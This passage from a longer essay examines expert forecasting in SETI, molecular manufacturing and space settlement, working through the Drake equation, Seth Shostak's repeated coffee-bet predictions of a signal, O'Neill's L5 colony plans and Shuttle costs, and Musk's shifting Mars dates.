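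Sceptics lacked the same evidence. In the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a physicist who had worked with scanning probe microscopes describes how atoms come away in clumps of unpredictable size, and how a stray gas molecule can shift a carbon atom just enough to spoil a bond. Another commenter replies that these are ordinary engineering problems, and gives the example of a tiny ratchet, which will hardly ever slip backwards if each step uses 20 times the typical thermal energy. The physicist answers that an impossible design and a difficult one can look alike for a long time, because in both cases researchers keep meeting problems that seem solvable. Researchers can tell the two apart only by building something, and hardly anyone tried to for two decades.

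The people who eventually tried were mostly believers. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces the Ottawa laboratory back to Nanofactory Corporation, which was already at work in 2008 and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote both 2026 papers. Even with paid staff and proper equipment, the company needed about nine years after the purchase to place its first carbon atoms reliably, so more money in 2003 would probably not have produced a nanofactory by 2015. With that money, though, the forecasters might well have learned much sooner how far away they were.

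## SETI: when a signal would be found

The astronomer Frank Drake made the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in 1960, when he pointed a 26-metre dish in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars. Astronomers have since searched with much better equipment but have not confirmed any signal.

Fusion and nanotechnology specialists were forecasting when people would build something. Astronomers can plan how many stars to examine by a given year, but a SETI forecast also depends on whether anyone near those stars is transmitting, which astronomers cannot influence.

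### The Drake equation

In 1961 Drake helped to organise the first SETI conference, at Green Bank in West Virginia. There he proposed an equation for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy whose signals astronomers could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilisations each year, and L is the number of years each stays detectable. If one appears every ten years and each transmits for 10,000 years, about 1,000 are transmitting at any time.

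The table compares the values that the Green Bank participants favoured with the ranges used by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. (This is the same Eric Drexler who proposed molecular manufacturing.)

| Factor | Meaning | Green Bank, 1961 | Sandberg and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* | New stars per year in the galaxy | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
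| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of those planets where life begins | 1 | Almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of those that become detectable | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 1,000 to 100 million | 100 to 10 billion |

At Green Bank, the participants assumed that life and intelligence would always appear on a suitable planet. Their values for the first six factors make N between 0.02 and 0.5 times L. Sandberg and colleagues note that optimistic authors tend to get an N roughly equal to L. Drake later favoured an N of about 10,000, and the astronomer Carl Sagan about a million. The writer Isaac Asimov calculated 670,000.

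Astronomers have since learned a lot about the first three factors. Planets are common, and the galaxy probably has billions of Earth-sized ones at a suitable distance from their stars. But Earth is still the only place known to have life. Optimists point out that life started early here. Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, cites Australian rocks with what seem to be the remains of bacterial colonies from 3.5 billion years ago, and infers that life probably begins in many places (*When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, 2009). Sandberg and colleagues cite an objection by Brandon Carter and William McCrea. If intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, it will appear only on planets where life began early. Intelligent beings would therefore find that life began early on their own planet, even if life hardly ever begins.

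The evidence on intelligence is just as limited. Shostak notes that the brains of some dolphins grew much larger relative to their bodies over about 50 million years, which suggests that intelligence can evolve more than once. He also quotes a palaeontologist who doubted that dinosaurs would have built radios if an asteroid had not killed them, because they had already had 150 million years to become intelligent and had not done so.

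### Drake's forecast of a signal before 2000

In a 1992 book written with Dava Sobel, Drake said he fully expected to see the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence before 2000. NASA had just begun a ten-year search with a budget of $100 million. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times (1992) suspected that Drake's real aim was to secure public support, and could not tell whether he was writing as "huckster or scientist".

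The reviewer also noticed that Drake's optimism relied on assuming that 1% of civilisations last for a billion years. That 1% would raise the average lifetime, L, to at least 10 million years, even if all the others vanished at once. If N roughly equals L, there would then be about 10 million civilisations, a thousand times Drake's usual figure. The estimate depends almost entirely on a guess about the few civilisations that last longest, and no astronomer in 1992 had any evidence about them.

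Congress cancelled the NASA search in 1993, and SETI in the United States has since relied mainly on private money. As with the 1976 fusion plan, the specialists did not get the programme they had expected. But the cancellation only partly excuses Drake's forecast. If 10,000 civilisations are scattered among 100 billion stars, only one star in ten million has one. By 2009, according to Shostak, astronomers had carefully examined fewer than 1,000 stars over a wide range of frequencies.

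### Shostak's calculation

Seth Shostak tried to replace such expectations with a calculation, which he presented at an astronautical congress in Bremen in October 2003. *Acta Astronautica* accepted a version in 2004. Space Daily's *First Contact Within 20 Years* (2004) describes his assumptions. He took N to be between 10,000 and 1 million in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so astronomers would have to examine an average of between 100,000 and 10 million stars to find one civilisation.

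The other half of the calculation was the speed of the search. A SETI receiver splits radio noise into millions of narrow channels and checks each one, so its speed depends heavily on computers. Shostak assumed computing power would double every 18 months until 2015 and every 36 months after that. He also counted on planned telescopes, especially the Allen Telescope Array, a group of small dishes in northern California that the SETI Institute could use full-time.

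A simplified calculation shows where the dates come from. Suppose astronomers had examined 1,000 stars by 2004, and the total then doubled as fast as computing power, every 18 months until 2015 and every three years after that. Reaching 100,000 stars would take 6.6 doublings, or ten years. Reaching 10 million would take 13.3 doublings. About 7.3 of them would happen before 2015, and the other six would take another 18 years.

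| Civilisations in the galaxy (N) | Stars to examine | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2014 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 2023 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 2033 |
| 100 | 1 billion | 2053 |

Shostak's own dates were similar but somewhat earlier. In his Bremen speech, *Alien life is not so far away* (2003), he gave a range from 2014 to 2027, and in 2004 he predicted a detection within two decades. By these dates, astronomers should expect to have found one civilisation on average. If civilisations are scattered at random, there is a 37% chance of finding none by then. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, astronomers would need to examine three times as many stars, which would take nearly five more years at the slower rate of doubling.

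Because the search speeds up exponentially, large disagreements about N lead to small disagreements about the date. Drake's and Sagan's values differ by a factor of 100, but their dates in the table differ by only 19 years. Shostak told the Bremen audience that a "rather definite prediction" was possible despite the wide range of assumptions. That is true within his range, but the calculation gives no date for someone who thinks humans are alone in the galaxy.

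### Who chose the range of N

At a convention in 2010, Shostak defended his range as the range of estimates from "people who have started and worked on SETI", according to Live Science's *Proof of Aliens Could Come Within 25 Years, Scientist Says*. He added that these people "may know what they're talking about". In 2004 he had said that his assumptions were those of the SETI research community.

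Self-selection is most likely to affect the forecast here. Someone who thought N was far below one would have had little reason to start a search, so a range taken from the founders leaves out most of the people who expected a search to fail. Sandberg and colleagues found dozens of published estimates of N, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million. The lowest is about 30 million times smaller than Drake's 10,000, which Shostak treated as the cautious end of the range.

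The founders' knowledge is a weak defence of their range. Radio astronomers know more than other people about telescopes and probably about stars, but the least certain factors concern the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence and the survival of civilisations. Building a better receiver teaches an astronomer nothing about those subjects. (Surveys of astrobiologists, including one about the planet K2-18b, cover a wider group.)

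Specialists can believe that the galaxy has many detectable civilisations without forecasting early contact. Paul Shuch, who led the SETI League, a separate organisation in New Jersey, imagined a universe "teeming with life, much of it intelligent". But he wrote in his editorial *When Will We Achieve Contact?* that his colleague should have known better than to predict an event that humans could not control.

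Shuch thought Shostak had made the forecast to help attract investors. The Allen Telescope Array needed outside money, and investors would want to know when to expect a return. The traditional answer, which ranged from "maybe today" to "maybe never", would not satisfy them. Shuch was guessing at Shostak's motives, though not as a rival, since he wanted the fundraising to succeed. Shostak may have both believed the forecast and found it useful.

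Shostak told an audience at the California Institute of Technology in 2009 that everyone in SETI has an answer to when they will find something, and that the answer is "tightly correlated" with the number of years until that person retires. He was partly joking and offered no data. His own forecast does not fit the pattern. In 2003 he allowed two dozen years for finding a signal, a period that would end well past any normal retirement for someone who finished his doctorate in 1972.

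### A cup of coffee, due in two dozen years

Shostak has often bet on his forecast, promising everyone in the audience a cup of coffee if he is wrong. Centauri Dreams' *A Hunt for ET in Binary Systems?* (2006) reports one such bet in Ohio, and he wrote about another in Nautilus' *If ET Exists, We’ll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (2016). Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out* covers an October 2017 talk where he recalled the Bremen bet. The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens* describes a later version.

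| Year | Shostak's forecast | Falls due | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Within two dozen years (Bremen) | 2027 | 24 |
| 2004 | Within two decades | 2024 | 20 |
| 2006 | Within two dozen years | 2030 | 24 |
| 2009 | Within two dozen years | 2033 | 24 |
| 2010 | Within 25 years | 2035 | 25 |
| 2014 | Within two dozen years | 2038 | 24 |
| 2016 | By 2035 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2017 | Bremen bet repeated | 2027 | 10 |
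| 2020 | By 2036 | 2036 | 16 |
| 2026 | Before 2035 | End of 2034 | 8 |

Only the 2004 forecast has failed so far. The Bremen bet is due in October 2027, and the others between 2030 and 2038. Because Shostak has several open bets, anyone who wants to score him should decide in advance which ones count. Each stake is only a cup of coffee, though the total would be larger if everyone in his audiences claimed one.

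From 2003 to 2014, Shostak's predicted date for finding a signal slipped by a year every year, as in the joke about fusion. This is suspicious because he based his forecast on working through a list of stars, so the remaining time should have shrunk by 11 years if the search had kept to its schedule. Since 2016 he has mostly kept to about 2035.

Slow progress explains much of the earlier 11-year delay in the forecast date. In 2010 Shostak expected the Allen Telescope Array to be able to scan hundreds of thousands of stars by 2015, but in 2014 he put the total at a few thousand star systems. Making up a hundredfold shortfall takes 6.6 doublings, which is ten years at the faster doubling rate and twenty at the slower one.

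The target also became easier. In 2009 Shostak said that even with Drake's 10,000 civilisations, the search should succeed by 2027, after astronomers had listened to the nearest million star systems. He still gave a million as the target in later interviews. But if 10,000 civilisations are spread among 100 billion stars, a million randomly chosen stars have only about a 10% chance of including one. The lower target makes sense if astronomers can identify the tenth of stars where nearly all the civilisations are. Shostak did count only "interesting" star systems, but he told The Debrief that his "gut" told him a million was the right number.

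### The missing dishes

The Allen Telescope Array was supposed to have 350 dishes. Its builders stopped at 42, and the array shut down for most of 2011 for lack of money. With 12% of the planned collecting area, it can detect a given transmitter at about a third of the planned distance, so it can search about one twenty-fourth of the planned volume of space.

In 2009 Shostak said that the array would have 350 dishes "funding permitting", and in 2014 he said that his estimate depended on continued funding, which was then in serious trouble. He made this condition clearer over time, but the short form of the bet omits it.

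The shortage also exposed a weakness in relying on faster computers. Computing gets cheaper independently of SETI, but SETI projects still need money to buy computers. In 2016 the array could examine three stars at once. Shostak wrote that more computing power could raise the number to over 100, so the array was limited at least partly by money.

### Transmitters that astronomers would miss

Even a fully funded search might miss a civilisation around a star it examined. In his paper, Shostak assumed that the transmitters estimated by the Drake equation "are all detectable", and did not consider how powerful they were, how often they were switched on or whether astronomers were listening at the right frequencies. Shuch quoted this passage and gave Shostak credit for admitting the omissions, but argued that a useful prediction had to include these factors.

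Power matters because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Shostak expected the nearest civilisation to be between 200 and 1,000 light-years away, and the same transmitter would be 25 times fainter at 1,000 light-years than at 200. A civilisation might also transmit for a few minutes a year, or use something other than radio. Duric and Field (2003), in *On the Detectability of Intelligent Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argued that even if the galaxy were full of intelligent life, the chance of receiving a recognisable signal could be very low.

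Shuch was kinder two years later in a second editorial, *When Will We Reach India?* He called Shostak's method sound and his assumptions as valid as anyone's, and compared him to Columbus, who predicted when he would reach India and found something else. Shuch also admitted that he had wrongly predicted in the 1990s that amateurs would have 5,000 listening stations running by 2000. They built just over 100. That forecast concerned only human technology, which he considered reasonable to predict.

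Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, estimated how much of the possible search astronomers had completed. They described the search space as a "haystack" with eight dimensions, including a signal's position, strength, frequency, bandwidth and how often it repeats. The haystack extended about as far as the centre of the galaxy and included transmitters at least as strong as the Arecibo Observatory's radar. The major radio searches had together covered about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it. About 8,000 litres of water, enough to fill a large hot tub, is the same fraction of the Earth's oceans.

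An earlier estimate by the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues compared the portion searched to a single glass of seawater from the oceans. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), however, their figures ranged from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion. The fraction searched depends heavily on which signals count as possible, but it is tiny under any of these assumptions.

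These fractions are not the probability that the search should have succeeded, because Wright and colleagues gave empty space the same weight as space around stars, and radio frequencies that aliens might favour the same weight as any others. A thousand stars is one hundred-millionth of the galaxy's total, which is over a billion times larger than the fraction of the haystack searched. Shostak could reasonably reply that he needs to search only the most likely places. But he counts a star as finished once astronomers have examined it, and Wright and colleagues show that an examination can miss many kinds of signal. One large search of 692 stars ruled out only continuous, narrowband transmitters that were at least about half as strong as the Arecibo radar, operated within a limited range of frequencies, and had signals reaching the Earth at the time.

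### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Sandberg and colleagues raised a different objection, which applies even if every transmitter is easy to detect. People who use the Drake equation usually choose one best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses. The result can make a galaxy without other civilisations seem almost impossible even when the evidence allows for one.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with an imaginary equation in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives an average of 100 civilisations, and the chance that the galaxy is empty is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out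 empty 21% of the time. A few low draws can make the product tiny, and multiplying the best guesses leaves those cases out.

To apply this to the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined published estimates of the separate factors. The average N was 53 million, but the median was only 100, and N was below one in 30% of cases. When they used their own judgment of the scientific uncertainty instead, that share rose to 52%. Even the lower figure implies that a search of the galaxy has at most about a 70% chance of ever succeeding, however fast computers become. The simplified calculation above gives a date of 2053 for the median N of 100.

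The 52% figure depends on a debatable choice by Sandberg and colleagues, who represented the rate at which life begins as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks the rate is less uncertain would use a narrower curve and get a smaller chance of an empty galaxy. The 30% figure avoids this assumption but relies on published guesses, many from people interested enough in extraterrestrial life to write about the equation. If this self-selection made the guesses too high, the 30% figure understates the chance of an empty galaxy.

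### What a missed date would prove

In 2009 Shostak said that if a generation passed without a discovery, something would be "very fundamentally wrong with our assumptions". In 2016 he wrote that nobody could ever prove that aliens were not out there. Both can be true, because a missed date would show that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. There might be few transmitting civilizations, the search might have covered fewer stars than planned, or the transmitters might be too weak or too rarely switched on.

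Suppose Sagan was right that a million civilisations are transmitting. A search of 1,000 random stars would still have a 99% chance of finding nothing, even if it could detect every transmitter. A search of a million stars should find about ten civilisations, and would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding none. But if astronomers could detect only one transmitter in a hundred, the chance of finding none would be 90%. Finding nothing in a search of a million stars would therefore be strong evidence against a million easily detectable transmitters, but not against a million civilisations.

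Sandberg and colleagues found the same thing when they updated their estimate. Hearing nothing from 1,000 stars raised the chance that N is below one from 52% to 53%, and assuming no civilisation within about 60 light-years raised it to 57%.

The weight on evidence is therefore low in SETI for a different reason than in molecular manufacturing. Drexler's followers had hardly any experiments, while SETI astronomers have made observations for more than sixty years. From those observations they learn how fast their search is going but very little about N, so specialists and sceptics alike can follow all the evidence carefully and still hold roughly the belief about N that they started with.

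The absence of visitors might be stronger evidence about N than the absence of signals. Even with slow spacecraft, a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in tens of millions of years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if such civilisations usually spread and settle permanently, the lack of any settlement here raises to 99.6% the chance that N is below one. Shostak considers this a sweeping conclusion to draw from a local observation, like deciding that bears do not exist because there are none in the garden. The argument also depends on the assumption that civilisations settle everywhere they can reach. Wright and colleagues point out that people can fly anywhere on Earth within days, yet most places on its surface show no obvious sign of them.

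### The search in 2026

Funding for SETI rose greatly in 2015, when the billionaire Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year, $100 million search. Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* reports that the search has found no aliens but is still operating on ten telescopes. It first surveyed thousands of nearby stars, and now mostly analyses data collected while other astronomers choose where the telescopes point (*The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen*, abstract reproduced by Cowing, 2026). It has used more than 1.2 million pointings of the MeerKAT array in South Africa this way since 2022.

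It is now hard to say how many stars have been examined. In August, Cooper (2026) reported in *Are aliens running out of places to hide?* that astronomers may have scanned millions more stars than they had thought, which would take the total past Shostak's million without a detection. But a star counts as scanned only for transmitters strong enough to be detected at the star's distance, and Shostak's forecast assumed a more careful examination.

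The Allen Telescope Array is now making its largest survey yet, with 28 active dishes. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Shostak, presents the design and first results. The array looks at the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun. Once a year, anyone in that direction could see the Earth cross the Sun's face, and might choose that moment to send a signal. *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) reports that the survey has covered about 12% of its planned area. So far 25 of its plots contain signals that seem to come from the right direction, and the team will look again at the ten positions involved. No earlier candidate has proved to be an extraterrestrial signal. One in 1997, which remained a candidate for an unusually long time, came from a satellite studying the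 Sun.

Computing is still improving, as Shostak expected. *AI agents now steer SETI's telescope hunt for alien signals* (Rojas, 2026) describes software agents that can point the Allen array and analyse its data after a single request in plain language. This should help astronomers search more stars, but it does not strengthen the signal from a distant transmitter.

*Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026) argues that radio searches cost far less than the planned missions to look for simple life, and can reach a volume of space more than a million times larger. This argument does not depend on finding a signal soon, so a funder could accept it and still expect to wait centuries for one.

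Garkoti's *SETI scientist Seth Shostak is confident 'we will find evidence'* (2026) reports that Shostak offered the coffee bet again in November 2026, this time for evidence of "ET" before 2035. Garkoti explains "ET" as extraterrestrial life, which could include microbes and would be an easier bet to win than one on a radio signal. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) says Shermer has bet $1,000 that NASA and two other American scientific bodies will not confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030. Both men could win if the discovery comes between 2031 and 2034.

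## Space settlement: orbital colonies and Mars

People in a space settlement would raise children there and make most of what they need. Unlike the discovery of a signal, a settlement depends almost entirely on what people can build and will pay for. But forecast dates for settlement are harder to interpret than Shostak's, because someone who says that 10,000 people could be living in orbit by 1990 may be predicting it, campaigning for it, or both.

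Most of the best-known predicted dates for space settlement come from two campaigns. In the 1970s Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed giant colonies in orbit. More recently Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has promised a city on Mars.

### O'Neill's colonies

In 1967 O'Neill was a finalist for NASA's astronaut corps but was not chosen. Two years later he asked a group of first-year students whether a planet's surface was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He later wrote that the calculations began almost as a joke, and that he took them seriously when the numbers kept coming out right. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of American space campaigners, describes how O'Neill tried for years to publish the idea before Physics Today accepted it.

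O'Neill (1974), in *The Colonization of Space*, proposed hollow cylinders that spin about their long axis. People would live on the inside of the curved wall, and the spin would hold them against it as gravity holds people to the ground. The time T that a cylinder takes to turn once depends on its radius R and on the strength of gravity g that the designer wants:

T = 2π√(R/g)

To match gravity on Earth, a cylinder with a radius of 100 metres must turn about once every 20 seconds, and one with a radius of 3,200 metres about once every 114 seconds. The largest colonies would be pairs of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long, with strips of land between long windows and with mirrors to bring in sunlight. O'Neill assumed no exotic materials, and based his figure for cable strength on steel from the 1920s.

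The colonies would be at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from the Earth and the Moon, where an object can stay without using much fuel. The first colony would weigh 500,000 tonnes. Its builders would get 98% of that from the Moon, because bringing a kilogram to L5 from the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to bring it from the Earth. An electric track called a mass driver would throw lunar soil into space. O'Neill admitted in 1976 that the mass driver existed only on paper, but said that engineers could build it with "complete assurance of success". Volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a small working model the next year.

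The colonists would pay for the project by building solar power satellites, which turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Earth as microwaves. Engineers had already studied such satellites, but launching them from Earth cost too much. In *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) calculated that satellites made at L5 from lunar material could compete with coal and nuclear power. The first colony would take six years to build. Each colony would then build a copy of itself in two years until there were 16, and each would make two satellites a year. Electricity sales would repay the whole investment, with 10% interest, in 24 years.

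At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed becomes a debt of $2.59 after ten years, so a ten-year delay before the first sale would have more than doubled the debt on money already spent.

| Colony | Population | Earliest date, as given in 1974 | Date given in 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10,000 | 1988 | Before 1990 |
| Model 2 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 1996 | None |
| Model 3 | 200,000 to 2 million | 2002 | Early in the next century |
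| Model 4 | 200,000 to 20 million | 2008 | 2025 |

These forecasts were all conditional. The 1974 article said that people could build colonies "within the next two decades" and called its dates the earliest possible. The 1976 article began its forecast with "if we were to start now". In less than two years, the date for the largest colony slipped by 17 years, but the date for the first colony, which O'Neill was asking governments to fund, hardly changed.

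### What the Shuttle was supposed to do

Although only 2% of the first colony's mass would come from the Earth, the budget depended on how cheaply rockets could lift it. At a meeting in Princeton in May 1974, one NASA and two Princeton engineers had estimated freight costs of $190 to $400 a pound for rockets using engines then in development for the Space Shuttle. O'Neill allowed $425. In 1977 a NASA summer study produced a more detailed plan to begin in 1985 and have three power satellites running by 1992. Brandt-Erichsen (1994), in *Brief History of the L5 Society*, recalls that the plan assumed the Shuttle would make launches much cheaper and fly 60 times a year.

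| | Planned | Achieved by the Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Freight cost per pound, in 1972 dollars | $425, all the way to L5 | Nearly $5,000, to low orbit only |
| Flights per year | 60 | 9 at most, 4.5 on average |
| Time to lift 10,000 tonnes to low orbit | About 6 years | About 41 years at the best rate |

The Shuttle's cost per pound here is the programme's total cost, roughly $200 billion in 2010 dollars, divided among 135 flights, assuming each flew full. The extra cost of one more flight, about $450 million near the end of the programme, still works out to about $1,400 per pound. The last row assumes ordinary Shuttles carrying about 27 tonnes, whereas O'Neill wanted a modified version that would have carried more.

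In 1974, O'Neill estimated that the first colony would cost $30.7 billion, including $17.3 billion to carry people and freight from Earth. If transport alone had cost ten times as much, the total would have been about $186 billion.

Fusion's planners could say that they never received the machines in their plan, but the American government did pay for the Shuttle, which missed both targets by a wide margin. If Congress had adopted O'Neill's programme in 1976, it would still have had to wait for a better rocket.

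O'Neill's followers took their overoptimistic launch forecast from NASA, which had advertised about 60 Shuttle flights a year when it wanted approval for the program. O'Neill was also optimistic about costs. By 1976 he estimated that the first colony would cost $33 billion, while NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had calculated $200 billion and then $140 billion. Marshall's engineers assumed heavier power plants, more supplies and regular crew changes, and they seem to have included an allowance for unforeseen problems. O'Neill's lower figure looks like an example of the planning fallacy, because it left little room for anything to go wrong.

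### Who joined the L5 Society

Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small electronics company in Tucson, Arizona, read O'Neill's article and founded the L5 Society in August 1975. They announced that the society would disband at a mass meeting in a space colony, and its members adopted the slogan "L5 by '95". Michaud gives its membership as 126 in November 1975, about 3,000 by the late 1970s and 9,500 in 1984.

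The members included aerospace engineers, environmentalists, libertarians and many readers of science fiction. They disagreed about politics but all hoped to go into space themselves. Brandt-Erichsen, who became an officer of the society, writes that members believed they would live in space within their lifetimes.

His own story is the clearest case of self-selection in any of the four fields. When he first saw a book on space colonies in a shop, he passed it by because he thought it was about things 200 years away. Later he bought a cheaper edition, decided halfway through the second chapter that people could do this "right now", and joined immediately. Because he joined only once he expected a short wait, a survey of members would have missed his earlier view.

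O'Neill's correspondence shows how misleading such a sample can be. His letters ran 100 to 1 in favour of colonies, but when volunteers in Tucson telephoned a random sample of residents, about two-thirds of those who had heard of the project supported it, or roughly 2 to 1. The people who wrote to O'Neill were plainly not typical, although the volunteers were themselves supporters and both figures measure approval rather than expected dates.

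Self-selection also affected studies that looked independent. In 1975, 28 physical and social scientists spent ten weeks at a NASA research centre studying O'Neill's idea. They found no insurmountable problem and recommended that the United States take steps towards colonies. According to Michaud, Mark Hopkins, an economics student whom O'Neill had invited, did most of the economic work. Hopkins had tried at school to find a way to travel faster than light, and he later became the L5 Society's vice-president. The study was therefore not independent of the existing enthusiasm for space settlement, though that doesn't make his calculations wrong.

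The society also overlapped with the field of molecular manufacturing. Eric Drexler was O'Neill's first research assistant on colonies and one of the society's most active directors before he published *Engines of Creation*. Robert Freitas, who later planned to build diamond with microscope tips, had written a guide called *Lobbying for Space*. The two fields' forecasts are therefore not fully independent evidence about how specialists go wrong.

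Many people outside the society were hopeful too. John Yardley, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, said in January 1976 that a colony of 10,000 at L5 or on the Moon would be "very straightforward" and possible by 1990 with enough public support. Carl Sagan told Congress that the engineering seemed perfectly well worked out, though very expensive. Some of the more practical doubts came from Gerald Driggers, an engineer who was helping O'Neill and later led the L5 Society. Driggers, who designed the living quarters for the construction crew, thought O'Neill was naive about how the government and the aerospace industry worked.

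### Critics and the end of the money

Stewart Brand, the publisher of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, supported O'Neill but also printed his opponents in the 1977 collection *Space Colonies*. In it, the historian Lewis Mumford called such proposals "only technological disguises for infantile fantasies" and considered them a symptom of the culture that had built nuclear weapons. In *The Futurist* the same year, the physicist Paul Csonka warned that colonies would be undemocratic, might fight one another and could become prison islands. He wanted a moratorium on large colonies.

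These critics mostly argued that people should not build colonies, which has little bearing on when they could. Mumford's letter would have been just as relevant if the first colony had been due in 1988 or 2088. The objection that did bear on the date was about cost. Michaud reports that most outside observers found the economic analyses by O'Neill's team optimistic, and they were right about that.

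O'Neill's political support soon weakened. After a 1977 television programme about his followers, Senator William Proxmire promised "not one cent for this nutty fantasy". The Department of Energy spent about $25 million on studies of solar power satellites between 1977 and 1980, but the Carter administration left the next $5.5 million out of its budget. L5 members telephoned Congress persistently but could not get the money restored. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised the government to spend nothing on developing the satellites for ten years. George Hazelrigg, who had helped make the 1974 freight estimates, partly blamed the fusion lobby inside the Department of Energy.

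That left O'Neill dependent on private money. He had founded a donation-funded research institute in 1977, and in 1983 he set up a satellite navigation company, Geostar, which was supposed to pass part of its revenue to the institute. In a 1981 book, he wrote that by 2081 more Americans might live in space colonies than in the United States. This is a much larger event than a first colony of 10,000, so the 91 years between the two dates don't measure a delay in his forecast. But he was no longer promising something that most of his readers would live to see. O'Neill, who died in 1992, had hoped to retire in space.

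### Asimov's 2026

In the July 1976 issue of National Geographic, the science writer Isaac Asimov described life in an orbital colony in 2026. That year is nearly over and no such colony exists. The two space stations in orbit together usually hold about ten people, who go home after some months and depend on supplies from the ground.

Asimov seems to have picked a round half-century rather than calculated the year. A year earlier, in a statement to Congress, he had called an ecologically independent colony a goal for "the next century", meaning by about 2075. O'Neill had worked out his expectations for the same period, and they were more ambitious. He thought colonies for several million people could be operating by 2025. He also thought that by about 2018, emigration could be practical each year for more people than were being added to the world's population (roughly 80 million in 2018).

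Writers have also predicted dates that were too late. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer who described space habitats early in the twentieth century, was as devoted to spaceflight as anyone in the L5 Society. Yet according to Michaud, he chose 2017 for the first flight into space, 56 years later than Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961.

### Dates for Mars

Musk told the Wall Street Journal in 2011 that SpaceX would put a person on Mars in ten years at best and 15 to 20 at worst. *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* (Kelvey) and Quillette (2025) trace his later dates, first for SpaceX's Dragon capsule and then for Starship, a giant rocket meant to be fully reusable. *Musk Embraces the Moon* covers his more recent plan for 2026 and 2028, and the Davidson Institute describes his plan for a colony that could survive without Earth.

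Mars One, a Dutch venture that began in 2012, planned to send volunteers on a one-way trip to Mars and pay for it partly with a television programme, but it had no rocket of its own.

| Stated in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Musk: a person on Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst | Best case missed; the worst case runs to 2031 |
| 2012 | Mars One: first four settlers land in 2023 | Moved to 2025, 2027 and 2032; bankrupt in 2019 |
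| 2016 | Musk: an uncrewed Dragon on Mars by 2018 | Cancelled |
| 2016 | Musk: first crew leaves in 2024 | Missed |
| 2017 | Musk: an uncrewed Starship on Mars in 2022 | Missed |
| 2020 | Musk: a crew on Mars by 2026, perhaps 2024 | Missed |
| 2024 | Musk: five uncrewed Starships leave in 2026, a crew in 2028 | First part missed, second part abandoned |
| 2024 | Musk: an independent colony within 20 years | Due in 2044 |
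| February 2026 | Musk: a city on the Moon in under 10 years, on Mars in "20+" | Moon city due by 2036; no latest date for Mars |
| December 2026 | Musk: an uncrewed Starship on Mars in 5 to 6 years | Due in 2031 or 2032 |

Between 2016 and 2026, Musk's date for the first uncrewed Mars landing moved from 2018 to 2031 or 2032, a slip of 13 or 14 years in ten. His dates for a crew looked better for a while, because the shortest wait he predicted fell from ten years in 2011 to four in 2024. Extending that trend would have put a crew's departure in the early 2030s.

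That trend ended in February 2026, when Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to the Moon. His reason, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon* (2026), was that a lunar city would take much less time. The Space Review adds that the company was already under pressure to speed up the lunar lander it is building for NASA. A company's successive target dates can show steady progress and then become irrelevant because the company, or its largest customer, changes priorities. SpaceX still intended to start on a Martian city within five to seven years, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to ‘self-growing city’ on the moon*.

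Musk gave his latest dates in a podcast interview in December. According to *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he hopes to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in 2028 and sees a fairly good chance of landing people there by the end of that year. The first ships to Mars will carry no crew, because SpaceX has to check that the landing system is reliable.

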